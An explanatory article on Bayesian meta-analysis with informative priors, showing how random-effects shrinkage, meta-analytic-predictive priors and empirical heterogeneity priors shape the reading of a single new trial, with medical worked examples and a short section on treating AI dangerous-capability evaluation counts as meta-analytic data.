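# Bayesian meta-analysis with informative priors: reading a single new trial against earlier evidence, and whether the method carries over to AI safety evaluations

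## What does it mean to read one study in the light of others?

Meta-analysis uses statistics to combine the results of separate studies of the same question. In a Bayesian meta-analysis, the analyst describes what is known about each unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises that distribution when new results come in. The distribution before the revision is called the prior. An informative prior is narrow enough to change the conclusion noticeably, and analysts often estimate it from earlier studies. Medical researchers have used these methods heavily, partly because clinical trials are expensive and many are small. People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour have a similar difficulty, since a published safety result may rest on as few as ten attempts.

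A much-used example is a set of randomised experiments in eight American schools on coaching for the verbal section of the SAT, the college admission test. Donald Rubin analysed the experiments together in 1981, and *How trace plots help interpret meta-analysis results* (Röver, Rindskopf and Friede, 2023) reanalyses them. At the school labelled A, coached pupils gained 28.4 points more than uncoached ones, the largest difference of the eight. This estimate, written y, has a standard error, written s, of 14.9 points, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary by chance if the school repeated the experiment many times. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 57.6, so school A's data are compatible with no benefit and with a very large one. The other seven estimates lie between −2.8 and 18.0. What should someone who knows those seven results believe about coaching at school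 A?

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' theorem combines a prior distribution for the true effect with a likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed estimate for each value the true effect might have. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product so that its total probability is one gives the posterior, the distribution for the true effect after taking the new data into account. This doesn't require individual records of pupils or patients. Spiegelhalter (2004) notes in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* that an estimate y and standard error s from ordinary statistical software can serve as a normal likelihood, a bell curve with centre y and standard deviation s. In clinical trials, y is often the logarithm of an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event such as death in the treated and control groups.

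If the prior is also normal, with mean m and standard deviation d, the arithmetic is short. The precision of a quantity is one over its variance, and the posterior mean is the average of m and y weighted by their precisions:

posterior mean = (m/d² + y/s²) / (1/d² + 1/s²)

Suppose a reader's prior for school A has a mean of 6 points, close to the precision-weighted average of the other seven results, and a standard deviation of 10 to allow for real differences between schools. Then

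(6/100 + 28.4/222) / (1/100 + 1/222) ≈ 13.0.

The precisions add, so the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(1/100 + 1/222), or about 8.3 points, which is smaller than that of either the prior or the new estimate. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true effect with 95% posterior probability, runs from about −3 to 29 points. Under this prior, the probability that coaching at school A helped at all is 94%, and a gain of 50 points is no longer plausible.

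A confidence interval does not give the probability that the true value lies inside it. Röver (2017) explains in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* that a confidence procedure aims to capture the true value at a fixed rate whatever that value is, while a credible interval achieves its stated rate on average over the prior. The credible interval is therefore closer to what a reader wants to know, but a reader has reason to accept it only if they accept the prior.

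Spiegelhalter holds that there is no single correct prior. A trial's sponsor, a regulator and a sceptical clinician may start with different priors, and a useful analysis shows each of them what they would believe after seeing the data. He also points out that "prior" need not mean earlier in time. It refers to what the rest of the evidence would support if the result in hand did not exist, so in the coaching example the other seven experiments can supply the prior for school A whether they finished before school A's experiment or after it.

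Declining to use a prior also involves making assumptions. Spiegelhalter repeats a calculation by the statistician Richard Simon. Suppose that 10% of the treatments entering trials work, that a trial detects a working treatment 80% of the time, and that it gives a positive result for a useless one 5% of the time. Then 36% of the positive results are false. Someone who takes each positive trial at face value is in effect assuming that working treatments are much more common than 10%.

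### Separate, identical or similar effects

The prior was 6, give or take 10. The other seven results suggested its centre, but its width was a guess at how much schools differ, and that guess strongly affected the result. In a meta-analysis, analysts try to estimate the width from the studies themselves, and they can take broadly three positions on it.

The first is to treat the studies as unrelated. School A's effect is then estimated at 28.4 points, give or take 14.9, regardless of the other schools' results. The opposite extreme is to assume that all eight experiments measured one common effect and that their results differ only by chance. The estimate for every school, including A, is then the precision-weighted average of the eight, about 7.9 points. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, accept a common effect for cases such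 as flawless measurements of the same physical constant. They think it untenable for most medical and social research, where studies differ in participants, treatments and outcomes, unless the treatment has no effect in any of them.

Between the two lies the assumption that the effects differ but resemble each other. The standard version is a model with two levels:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

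Here θᵢ is the study effect, the true effect under the conditions of study i. The study effects vary around an average effect μ, and their standard deviation τ is the heterogeneity. Study i yields an estimate yᵢ, which typically differs from θᵢ by about sᵢ. The analyst observes only the y's and s's and must infer everything else. In the two extreme cases, setting τ to zero gives all studies a common effect, and letting τ grow without limit means each study is estimated from its own data alone. The model assumes that each s is known exactly, and that the study effects follow a normal distribution, which is chosen mostly for mathematical ease.

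Because the two sources of scatter add up, the estimates have a variance of τ² + s² around μ and look more diverse than the true effects. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues warn against reading a plot of observed results as a plot of true effects. In the coaching data, for example, the eight estimates span more than 30 points, yet when Röver and colleagues fitted the model with flat priors, which favour no value of μ or τ over another, the most probable value of τ was zero. Its posterior median was 5.2 points, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 17.3, so eight studies are too few to estimate precisely how much schools differ. Eight is nonetheless a large number by medical standards. Röver cites surveys of the Cochrane Library, the main archive of systematic reviews in health care, in which the median meta-analysis combined three studies.

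When we average over that uncertainty about τ, the estimate for school A falls to 10.5 points, with a 95% credible interval from −3.3 to 29.9. Statisticians call this movement towards the average shrinkage, and its size depends on s and τ. School A had the highest of eight noisy results, so it probably had some luck, but it is still the school most likely to have the largest true effect.

### Three different questions

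The same fitted model gives estimates of three effects that are easy to confuse. They are the effect in this particular study (θ), the average effect across similar studies (μ), and the effect in a study that nobody has run yet, which Higgins and colleagues write as θ_new.

Jones, Ades and colleagues (2018), in *Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis*, give a medical example in which the average effect is clear but the effect in a new trial is not. Seventeen trials compared intravenous immunoglobulin, an antibody preparation, with standard care in adults with severe sepsis. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the treatment. The average odds ratio was 0.45, with a 95% credible interval from 0.28 to 0.67, which is strong evidence of benefit. But the effects varied a great deal between trials, with τ at 0.54 on the logarithmic scale. A rough calculation that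 holds τ at that value and includes the uncertainty about μ puts the odds ratio in a new trial anywhere between about 0.14 and 1.4, so the treatment could harm the patients in the next trial even though it appears to save lives on average.

Published meta-analyses mostly report μ, a practice that *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* describes as conventional and as a problem. Higgins and colleagues show how much this can hide by comparing two sets of studies. One was eight trials of human albumin in critically ill patients, whose results showed no heterogeneity. The other was an artificial set of 80 studies with widely differing results. The estimate of μ and its standard error were identical in the two sets. A doctor would want to know which set the evidence resembled, but could not tell from μ alone. Higgins and colleagues consider the distribution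 of θ_new potentially the most relevant and complete result a meta-analysis can offer.

The choice of question also affects how useful a new study seems. Jones and colleagues imagined another immunoglobulin trial, meant to show an odds ratio below 0.6. If the target is the effect in the new trial itself, the chance of success rises with the number of patients towards a ceiling of 91%. If the target is μ, and the prior stays the same, the ceiling is 32%, and the trial is already close to it with 500 patients. A single trial, however large, reveals only its own θ, and recruiting more patients does not bring that θ closer to μ. Jones and colleagues conclude that people planning a trial rarely want to know μ, and the same is true of most people reading one.

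### What a person accepts in accepting the model

In the Bayesian account, results from other schools count as evidence about school A because we judge the studies to be exchangeable. This means that, before seeing the results, we know nothing that would make us predict one study's effect differently from another's. Formally, the joint probability distribution of θ₁, θ₂ and the rest stays the same however we shuffle the labels.

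To judge whether effects are exchangeable, an analyst can cover the column of results and look at what remains. If only a list of schools from A to H is left, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in A than in F, and can treat the effects as exchangeable. If the analyst knew that school A's course was twice as long as the others, they would expect a larger effect there, and pulling A's estimate towards the average would ignore that knowledge. For such cases, Higgins and colleagues allow a weaker assumption, that the effects are exchangeable once the model has accounted for the known difference. Exchangeability concerns what the analyst knew before seeing the results, so noticing afterwards that A had the highest score is not an objection to it.

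This judgement does not require the studies to be a random sample from a larger population of studies. They never are, because researchers design each trial with the previous ones in mind. Higgins and colleagues regard not having to imagine such a sampling process as a substantial philosophical advantage of the Bayesian approach.

Exchangeability is more demanding in another respect, because it implies that the studies are similar in whatever characteristics alter the size of the effect. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* points out that no analyst can verify this. A large τ does not by itself refute exchangeability, since exchangeable effects may differ widely, nor does a small τ establish it. Someone who knows the subject has to look at how the studies were done and judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

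### An AI safety result as data

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes safety evaluations that test what an AI model will produce from those that test what people can do with it. Uplift trials belong to the second group. They compare people who have access to a model with people who do not, and are the evaluations most like a clinical trial. Most other results are counts of x failures in n attempts by a named model, running in a named scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated tries). The attempts are scored by a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and may be wrong. A "failure" is a failure of safety, so in a test of dangerous capabilities it means that the model succeeded at the task.

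A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test advanced AI, contains typical examples. The two bodies gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the most capable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. On a separate benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in 0 of 41 samples, while the strongest models averaged 20.

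A result of one success in ten can go into the two-level model once it is converted to log odds. This makes y equal to ln(1/9), or about −2.2, and the usual approximation gives an s of about 1.05. Converted back to a success rate, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 47%, which is at least as vague as school A's result. The result of 0 out of 41 can't be converted this way because the logarithm of zero is not finite, so modeling it requires a likelihood built for counts.

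The θ behind such a figure depends on the test conditions. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and UK AISI / CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models they used for comparison. In a 2026 report on trends in frontier AI, UK AISI acknowledges that its token limit and simple scaffold artificially lower the success rates in one set of its tests. The meaning of n also varies. Ten attempts at one attack are repetitions of a single task, but UK AISI also reports averages over 70 tasks with five attempts at each, and those 350 attempts are not 350 independent pieces of evidence about one rate.

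A bare success rate also differs from the trial results above because it has no control group. An odds ratio compares two groups within the same trial, so some of that trial's peculiarities affect both groups and cancel out. Without a control group, the peculiarities of the test remain in the success rate.

None of this rules out pooling, because a model with μ and τ is designed to handle results that differ for reasons nobody has fully listed. But an analyst who wants to read Kimi K3's one in ten beside the earlier six and seven must first say whether μ would be an average over models, laboratories, scaffolds or tasks. The analyst must then ask whether anything already known about the three models, apart from these scores, would have predicted their order.

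## How far does a random-effects model pull a new result towards earlier ones?

Statisticians call the two-level model, with its average effect μ and heterogeneity τ, a random-effects model. If a reader accepts that a new study's effect is exchangeable with earlier ones, the model determines how far the new estimate should move towards them. The arithmetic is simplest if μ and τ are known exactly, which they never are, and when there are only a few earlier studies, uncertainty about τ greatly affects the answer.

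### If μ and τ were known

For someone who knew μ and τ, the upper level of the model would already be a prior for the new study effect θ, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Putting these into the precision-weighted average and multiplying top and bottom by s²τ² gives

posterior mean of θ = [s² / (s² + τ²)] × μ + [τ² / (s² + τ²)] × y

posterior variance of θ = s²τ² / (s² + τ²)

The weight on μ is the share of the scatter around μ that is due to chance. If that share is 80%, the best guess is that chance also accounts for 80% of the distance between the new estimate and μ, so the formula moves the estimate 80% of the way to μ.

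Suppose that earlier trials of a treatment have an average log odds ratio for death of −0.20, which is an odds ratio of 0.82. A new trial then gives an estimate of −0.60, an odds ratio of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.30. If τ is 0.15, the weight on μ is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0225), or 80%, and the estimate of the new trial's own effect is

0.80 × (−0.20) + 0.20 × (−0.60) = −0.28.

If τ is 0.60, the weight on μ drops to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 20%, and the estimate is −0.52. The posterior standard deviation is 0.27, compared with 0.13 for the smaller τ.

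| Assumption | Weight on earlier evidence | Log odds ratio (posterior SD) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Probability that the odds ratio is below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trial alone, flat prior | 0% | −0.60 (0.30) | 0.55 (0.30 to 0.99) | 62% |
| τ = 0.60, μ known | 20% | −0.52 (0.27) | 0.59 (0.35 to 1.01) | 51% |
| τ = 0.15, μ known | 80% | −0.28 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.58 to 0.98) | 4% |
| τ = 0.15, μ with standard error 0.10 | 73% | −0.31 (0.15) | 0.74 (0.54 to 1.00) | 9% |

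Shrinkage hardly changes the probability that the treatment helps at all, which is between 97% and 98% in every row, because the earlier trials also favoured the treatment. It has more effect on the estimated size of the benefit. Someone who reads the new trial alone would think it more likely than not that the treatment cuts the odds of death by at least 40%, while someone who knows that similar trials differ little would put the probability at one in 25.

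The model pulls a larger trial's result less towards earlier ones. With four times as many patients, s would be about 0.15, and at τ = 0.15 the same result would shrink only to −0.40.

### When μ and τ are uncertain

In practice μ is estimated from the earlier studies and has a standard error. If that standard error is 0.10, the prior for θ has a variance of τ² + 0.10², because θ may differ from μ and μ may differ from its estimate of −0.20. At τ = 0.15 the estimate of θ moves from −0.28 to −0.31, as in the last row of the table. At τ = 0.60 the extra 0.01 is negligible beside 0.36, and the estimate stays at −0.52.

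τ also limits how precisely we can estimate μ. The standard error of μ cannot fall below τ/√k, where k is the number of earlier studies, however many patients they include. Three very large trials could bring the standard error down to 0.10 if τ were 0.15, but it would take at least 36 if τ were 0.60.

Uncertainty about τ is more troublesome. A Bayesian analysis averages the estimates of θ for each value of τ, weighting each by the posterior probability of that τ. Suppose τ could only be 0.15 or 0.60, and the two values were equally probable given the data. The estimate of θ would then be −0.41, midway between −0.31 and −0.52. Its posterior standard deviation would be 0.24, partly because of the difference between those two estimates.

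Röver and colleagues recommend showing this dependence in a trace plot, which graphs every study's shrunken estimate against τ, with the posterior for τ underneath. In the coaching data, the estimate for school A rises from 7.9 points at τ = 0 to about 20 at the upper end of the 95% interval for τ. The averaged estimate of 10.5 doesn't show this variation.

The usual non-Bayesian procedure estimates τ and then treats the estimate as the true value. This works tolerably when there are enough studies to estimate τ precisely. With few studies, the estimate is often exactly zero, which reduces the model to a common-effect model. Röver cites a survey of Cochrane meta-analyses in which 57% of the estimates of τ were zero, and a comparison with simulated data which suggests that the method had missed real heterogeneity in many of those cases. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage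 estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2020) reports that the chance of a zero estimate approaches 50% for a handful of studies with moderate heterogeneity. In the worked example, an estimate of zero would pull the new result from −0.60 to −0.24.

Two studies provide very little information about τ because only the difference between their estimates bears on it. That difference has variance s₁² + s₂² + 2τ². If two trials each have a standard error of 0.30 and their estimates are −0.20 and −0.60, the difference of 0.40 is only about one and a half times as probable under τ = 0.15 as under τ = 0.60. The data therefore barely distinguish between these two values, which lead to very different conclusions, and a third study helps only a little.

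A flat prior on τ does not work with two studies if the prior on μ is also flat. The likelihood falls so slowly as τ grows that the posterior has infinite area, and Röver notes that no valid probability distribution results. The analyst therefore needs a prior based on outside knowledge of how much studies differ, usually from past meta-analyses. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools*, by Weber, Li and colleagues (2021), treats the choice of this prior as crucial when there are fewer than five trials. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (2026) describes it as the most controversial part of a Bayesian analysis of two studies.

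Some statisticians try to avoid the choice. Edgington's method gives a confidence interval that can widen as the two results move apart, without estimating τ. In simulations with three studies, it was less misleading than a common-effect analysis when the true effects differed. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) instead estimates τ from results for subgroups within each study, which makes an estimate of zero less likely. Both methods mainly help estimate a combined effect. Estimating θ for one particular study still requires a value or a distribution for τ.

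Even with more studies, τ can depend heavily on one of them. Röver and colleagues reanalyse trials of aspirin for preventing a second heart attack. One trial, AMIS, pointed towards harm, while the others pointed towards benefit. The posterior median of τ was 0.20 with AMIS and 0.094 without it. Excluding AMIS would therefore shrink the estimate for every other trial further towards μ. For a trial with a standard error of 0.15, the weight on μ would rise from 36% to 72%.

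### Earlier studies as a prior

An analyst can fit the model to all the studies together, old and new, and read off the estimate of θ for the new one. Alternatively, the analyst can fit the model to the earlier studies only, use it to predict the effect in a new study, and take the predicted distribution as the prior when the new result arrives. Statisticians call this distribution the meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior.

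The two routes give exactly the same posterior for θ because the new data depend on the earlier studies only through θ, so the earlier studies only set the prior for θ. Weber and colleagues credit this result to Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*.

The two routes agree in the worked example. At τ = 0.15, the MAP prior has mean −0.20 and variance 0.0225 + 0.01, and combining it with the new estimate gave −0.31. In the joint analysis, the new trial first moves μ from −0.20 to −0.233. The estimate of θ is then 80% of −0.233 plus 20% of −0.60, which is again −0.31. An analyst who mixed the two routes, for instance by taking −0.233 from a published meta-analysis that already includes the new trial and using it as the prior mean for that same trial, would wrongly count the trial's data twice.

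If the answers are identical, a MAP prior's advantage is mostly practical. Researchers can write it down before a trial begins, show it to a regulator and plan the trial around it. Weber and colleagues describe a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. In eight earlier trials, 127 of 513 patients on placebo had improved by a standard measure. After allowing for differences between trials, the statisticians derived a prior equivalent to data from about 43 placebo patients, of whom 11 had improved. This allowed them to give the drug to 24 patients and placebo to only six. Fifteen of the 24 improved, compared with one of the six, which met the trial's criterion of a 95% probability that the drug was better.

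The fall from 513 patients to 43 measures how much the model discounts the earlier trials. Statisticians call the 43 the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. The discount may still be too small if the earlier trials turn out to be irrelevant, so Weber and colleagues advise mixing a vague component into the prior.

### Borrowing from a single study

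Sometimes there is only one earlier study. A meta-analysis of one study sounds absurd, and Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, note that other researchers have shied away from it. But the model still works. With a flat prior on μ and a given τ, the MAP prior for the new effect is normal, with the earlier estimate y₁ as its mean and variance

s₁² + 2τ².

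The earlier study estimates its own effect θ₁ to within s₁. Both θ₁ and the new effect θ vary around the unknown μ with variance τ², so the difference between them has variance 2τ². One study gives no information about τ, so the posterior for τ is the same as its prior.

The term 2τ² doesn't shrink as the earlier study grows, so it limits the weight that even an enormous study can have. Suppose the evidence at −0.20 came from one trial of unlimited size. At τ = 0.15, it would have as much weight as a trial twice the size of the new one and would pull the estimate to −0.33. At τ = 0.60, it would have only an eighth of the new trial's weight, and the estimate would be −0.56.

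The heart-failure trial TOPCAT comes close to this limit. It compared the drug spironolactone with placebo in 3,445 patients and gave a hazard ratio of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.04. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur in two groups, and a value below 1 favours the drug. Röver and Friede turned the result into a MAP prior for a planned trial, SPIRIT-HF. Their prior for τ was half-normal with scale 0.25, which is the positive half of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25. The predicted hazard ratio for SPIRIT-HF ran from 0.41 to 1.95. TOPCAT's data alone would give a probability of about 94% that spironolactone helped the patients in that trial, but the probability of benefit in the new trial was only 71%. The prior's effective sample size was 399, or 12% of the patients in TOPCAT. Expected differences between trials account for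 about 95% of the prior's variance, so ten times as many patients in TOPCAT would hardly have narrowed it.

With so little data on τ, the scale of its prior matters a lot. Röver and Friede show this with a randomised trial of ramipril in only 20 children with Alport syndrome, an inherited kidney disease. The prior came from an observational study of 70 patients. With a scale of 0.5 for τ, those 70 patients carried about as much weight as 26. Halving the scale raised this to 46, and doubling it lowered it to 13. The shape of the distribution mattered much less. Six other combinations of shape and scale with the same median τ gave between 23 and 26.

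Two older methods of discounting turn out to be close relatives of this one. A power prior raises the earlier study's likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For a normal likelihood this changes the variance from s₁² to s₁²/a₀, as if only a fraction a₀ of the patients had taken part. For a fixed τ, the power prior and the MAP prior coincide when

a₀ = 1 / (1 + 2τ²/s₁²).

At τ = 0.25, this amounts to keeping 62% of the Alport patients but under 5% of those in TOPCAT. This correspondence shows why a fixed a₀ is risky. Counting a fifth of any earlier study sets no upper limit on its influence, because a fifth of a large enough study still outweighs a small trial. Röver and Friede prefer τ because an analyst can relate it to the size of the effects, whereas it is hard to justify one value of a₀ over another.

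The other related model is the bias allowance model. It treats the new study as a direct measurement of the effect of interest, and the earlier study as a measurement of that effect plus an unknown bias. If the bias has mean zero and standard deviation √2 × τ, and the prior on the effect is flat, the estimate for the new study is the same as in the random-effects model.

This equivalence bears on a common objection to the random-effects model, which is that it can seem odd to treat a randomised trial and a patient registry as two draws from one population of studies. The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, has raised this exchangeability assumption as a concern in guidance on using adult data to assess devices for children. Röver and Friede reply that with two studies nobody has to believe in a common average, only in a bias of uncertain size. They are right, but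 the bias version also makes the demanding assumption that the earlier study is as likely to err in one direction as in the other, which a reader who suspects that registries overstate the benefits of treatments would not accept.

### Twelve patients and a registry

Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is a fatal brain disease that about one or two people in a million develop each year. Varges and colleagues tested the antibiotic doxycycline against placebo in early-stage patients, but had to stop with 12 patients, seven on the drug and five on placebo. They also had observational data on 88 patients, 55 of whom had received doxycycline. The hazard ratio for death was 0.84 in the trial (log hazard ratio −0.173, standard error 0.631) and 0.61 in the observational data (log hazard ratio −0.499, standard error 0.249).

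Varges and colleagues pooled the two results by standard methods and reported an average hazard ratio of 0.633, with a confidence interval from 0.402 to 0.999. Setting τ to zero gives the same figures, to within rounding. The apparently significant result therefore depended on assuming that the trial and the observational data measured exactly the same effect.

Röver and Friede (2018), in *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation*, asked instead what the observational data add to the estimate for the randomised patients. They gave τ a half-normal prior with scale 0.5. The trial alone is compatible with hazard ratios from 0.24 to 2.90. With the observational data, the estimate is 0.69, with a 95% credible interval from 0.31 to 1.61. On the log scale, this interval is 66% as wide as the one from the trial alone. Without the observational data, the trial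 would have needed about 27 patients instead of 12 to reach the same precision. There is still a 16% probability that doxycycline did not help. The two results lowered the median of τ only from 0.34 to 0.28, so the analysis's assumptions about heterogeneity still come mostly from the prior.

A sceptic may worry that 88 observational patients will simply drown 12 randomised ones. In their 2020 paper, Röver and Friede show that an analyst can check this before seeing the results. With two studies and a given τ, the weight on the new trial's own estimate is

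(s₁² + 2τ²) / (s² + s₁² + 2τ²),

where s₁ belongs to the external study. The weight rises with τ, so its smallest possible value is the one at τ = 0. In this example that is 13.5%, whatever the results and whatever the prior for τ.

Once the analyst has chosen a prior for τ, the trial's weight has a higher floor. The posterior for τ depends on the two estimates only through the distance between them. It gives small values the most probability when the estimates agree exactly, so exact agreement produces the most borrowing and any disagreement raises the trial's weight. With the half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the floor is 38.9% and the actual weight was 39.5%. With a scale of 1.0, the floor is 52.1% and the actual weight was 53.1%.

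Statisticians call this dynamic borrowing. In an artificial example, Röver and Friede combine a trial of 25 patients with an external study of 400. The small trial has a weight of 29% when the two results coincide, which rises to 38% and then 63% as they move apart. When the two studies are about equally large, the external one has much less influence. In two trials of a method for monitoring babies during birth, each with several thousand participants, the later trial kept 74% of the weight, and its estimated risk ratio moved only from 0.67 to 0.61.

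Röver and Friede conclude that fears of external data overwhelming a trial are largely unwarranted. That is too reassuring for the doxycycline example. The floor that holds for every prior is 13.5%, and the higher figure of 38.9% depends on a prior that could hardly be tested against the data. A limit on the weight of the external data also doesn't make those data trustworthy.

*Doxycycline in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (2014) describes a larger randomised trial, with 121 patients in Italy and France, which its investigators stopped early because the drug showed no advantage. The hazard ratio was 1.1, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.7, and the investigators noted that this conflicted with earlier observational studies. In a rough calculation with τ held at 0.34, the estimated hazard ratio for the 12-patient trial is 0.70 if the observational data supply the prior and 0.99 if the larger randomised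 trial does. With both, it is 0.84, the same as the small trial's original estimate, but with a narrower interval of 0.41 to 1.71.

Leaving out the larger trial can be defended. The commentary *Creutzfeldt–Jacob disease* reports that some researchers suspected the trial had failed because most of its patients were already at an advanced stage, and that Varges and colleagues designed their study to test the drug at an earlier stage. If stage matters that much, the larger trial is not exchangeable with theirs. But the larger trial was randomised and the observational comparison was not, which is a reason to trust the trial more. The formulas cannot settle which difference matters more, and depending on the answer, the estimate is either a 30% reduction in the death rate or almost none.

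The model can also fail when the external study is relevant but effects differ more than is likely under the prior for τ. Röver and Friede simulated 10,000 pairs of studies in each of many settings. In the settings with a trial of 25 patients, a supporting study of 400 and a prior scale of 0.5, borrowing increased the effective sample size by 148% on average when the true τ was drawn from that prior, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.7% of the time. When the true τ was 1.0, which is improbable under that prior, they contained it only 84% of the time. Doubling the prior's scale raised coverage at that τ to 92.5%, but cut the average gain in effective sample size to 58% when τ was drawn from the wider prior.

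## Where do informative priors come from, and what can they say about a lone trial?

The doxycycline analysis depended heavily on a prior for τ that two studies could hardly test. Analysts can set such a prior by reasoning about how much the true effects of similar studies could plausibly differ, or by measuring how much effects have differed in past meta-analyses. Past meta-analyses also show how large average effects tend to be, which gives a prior for μ. With priors for both quantities, an analyst can apply the random-effects model even to a treatment tested only once.

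### Reasoning about plausible differences

*On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) recommends weakly informative priors for τ when there are few studies. Such a prior makes absurd values improbable but leaves the choice among reasonable values mostly to the data. The paper judges which values are absurd by translating τ into differences between studies. If τ is 1 on the log odds ratio scale, 95% of the true odds ratios lie between one-seventh and seven times the average, and those of two randomly chosen studies typically differ by a factor of 2.6. If τ is 0.1, the typical factor is only 1.1.

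They use a rule of thumb from Spiegelhalter and colleagues, who considered values of τ between 0.1 and 0.5 reasonable, values from 0.5 to 1 fairly high and values above 1 fairly extreme. The half-normal prior with scale 0.5, used for doxycycline, gives these ranges probabilities of 52%, 27% and 5%, with the remaining 16% on values below 0.1.

An analyst can also express τ as a number of patients. The standard error of a log odds ratio is roughly 4/√n, where n is the number of patients, so earlier trials, however many and however large, can add no more to the estimate of a new trial's θ than about (4/τ)² extra patients would. That is 256 patients if τ is 0.25, 64 if it is 0.5 and 16 if it is 1. An analyst who thinks earlier trials should never count for more than 64 patients has in effect chosen a τ of at least 0.5. When τ is in doubt, Röver and colleagues consider it less harmful to overestimate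 it than to underestimate it, because a larger τ brings the analysis closer to treating each study separately.

### Measuring differences in past meta-analyses

Turner and colleagues fitted a distribution for τ to meta-analyses of odds ratios in the Cochrane database. Röver and colleagues report that its median is 0.28 and that 95% of its values lie below 1.16. The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 has a median of 0.34, with 95% of its values below 0.98, so in this case the prior chosen by reasoning is similar to the one fitted to data.

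Other researchers have estimated priors for μ as well. *Bayesian model-averaged meta-analysis in medicine* (Bartoš, Gronau and colleagues, 2021) estimates them for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a pain score. It uses the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation among patients. *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Otte and colleagues, 2023) covers yes-or-no outcomes and the time until an event. Both papers reanalysed the Cochrane meta-analyses that had at least ten results and fitted distributions to the estimates of μ and τ.

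| Effect measure | Prior for μ: Student t centred on 0 | Prior for τ | Median of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | scale 0.43, 5 degrees of freedom | inverse-gamma (1.71, 0.40) | 0.29 |
| Log odds ratio | scale 0.58, 4 degrees of freedom | inverse-gamma (1.77, 0.55) | 0.38 |
| Log risk ratio | scale 0.32, 3 degrees of freedom | inverse-gamma (1.51, 0.23) | 0.19 |
| Log hazard ratio | scale 0.13, 2 degrees of freedom | inverse-gamma (2.42, 0.30) | 0.14 |
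| Risk difference | scale 0.03, 1 degree of freedom | half-normal, scale 0.10 | 0.07 |

A Student t distribution resembles a normal distribution but gives more probability to extreme values, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. The inverse-gamma is a skewed distribution for positive quantities, and the numbers in brackets here are its shape and scale.

The rows differ so much because τ is a standard deviation of effects, so it has the same units as the effects. Röver and colleagues give the example of a rate of change, which is seven times as large when expressed per week as when expressed per day, and so is its τ. A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 suits a log odds ratio, but it would be too wide to be useful for a risk difference, which must lie between −1 and 1 and whose fitted prior is one-fifth as wide.

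A prior belongs to one kind of outcome as well as to one scale, so converting the units is not always enough. Multiplying a standardised mean difference by 1.81 gives an approximate log odds ratio. For continuous outcomes in heart disease, Bartoš and colleagues found a scale of 0.42 for μ, which converts to 0.76. For yes-or-no outcomes in the same field, they found a scale of only 0.20. A plausible reason is that the yes-or-no outcomes are often deaths or heart attacks, which are harder to change than a measurement such as blood pressure. Statisticians have since begun to treat other quantities separately too. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) covers how much the difference in a treatment's effect between subgroups of patients varies from study to study.

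The scale of the prior for μ also varies by medical field, from 0.20 in heart disease to 1.13 in oral health for yes-or-no outcomes. A prior from the right field is more relevant, but it is based on less data. For continuous outcomes, the category for cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders had only one usable meta-analysis. Bartoš and colleagues dealt with this by partial pooling, which means estimating the fields together so that the estimates for fields with little data depend heavily on data from the others. The resulting prior for that category has a scale of 0.47, close to the 0.43 for medicine as a whole.

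When Bartoš and colleagues built these priors for τ, they left out every meta-analysis whose estimate of τ was below 0.01, because their own method gives separate weight to the possibility that τ is exactly zero. This excluded 37% of the meta-analyses with odds ratios. Without that separate weight, the priors overstate how much studies usually differ.

In 2021, Bartoš and colleagues found that priors based on past data predicted new results better than vague priors, though they describe the advantage as modest. They compared twelve combinations of priors on 2,406 meta-analyses that had not been used in the fitting. Each combination started with a probability of 8.3%. After the data were included, the best combination averaged 11%, and the worst, which used vague priors for both quantities, averaged 6%. But every meta-analysis in the test had at least three studies, and priors matter most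 when there are fewer.

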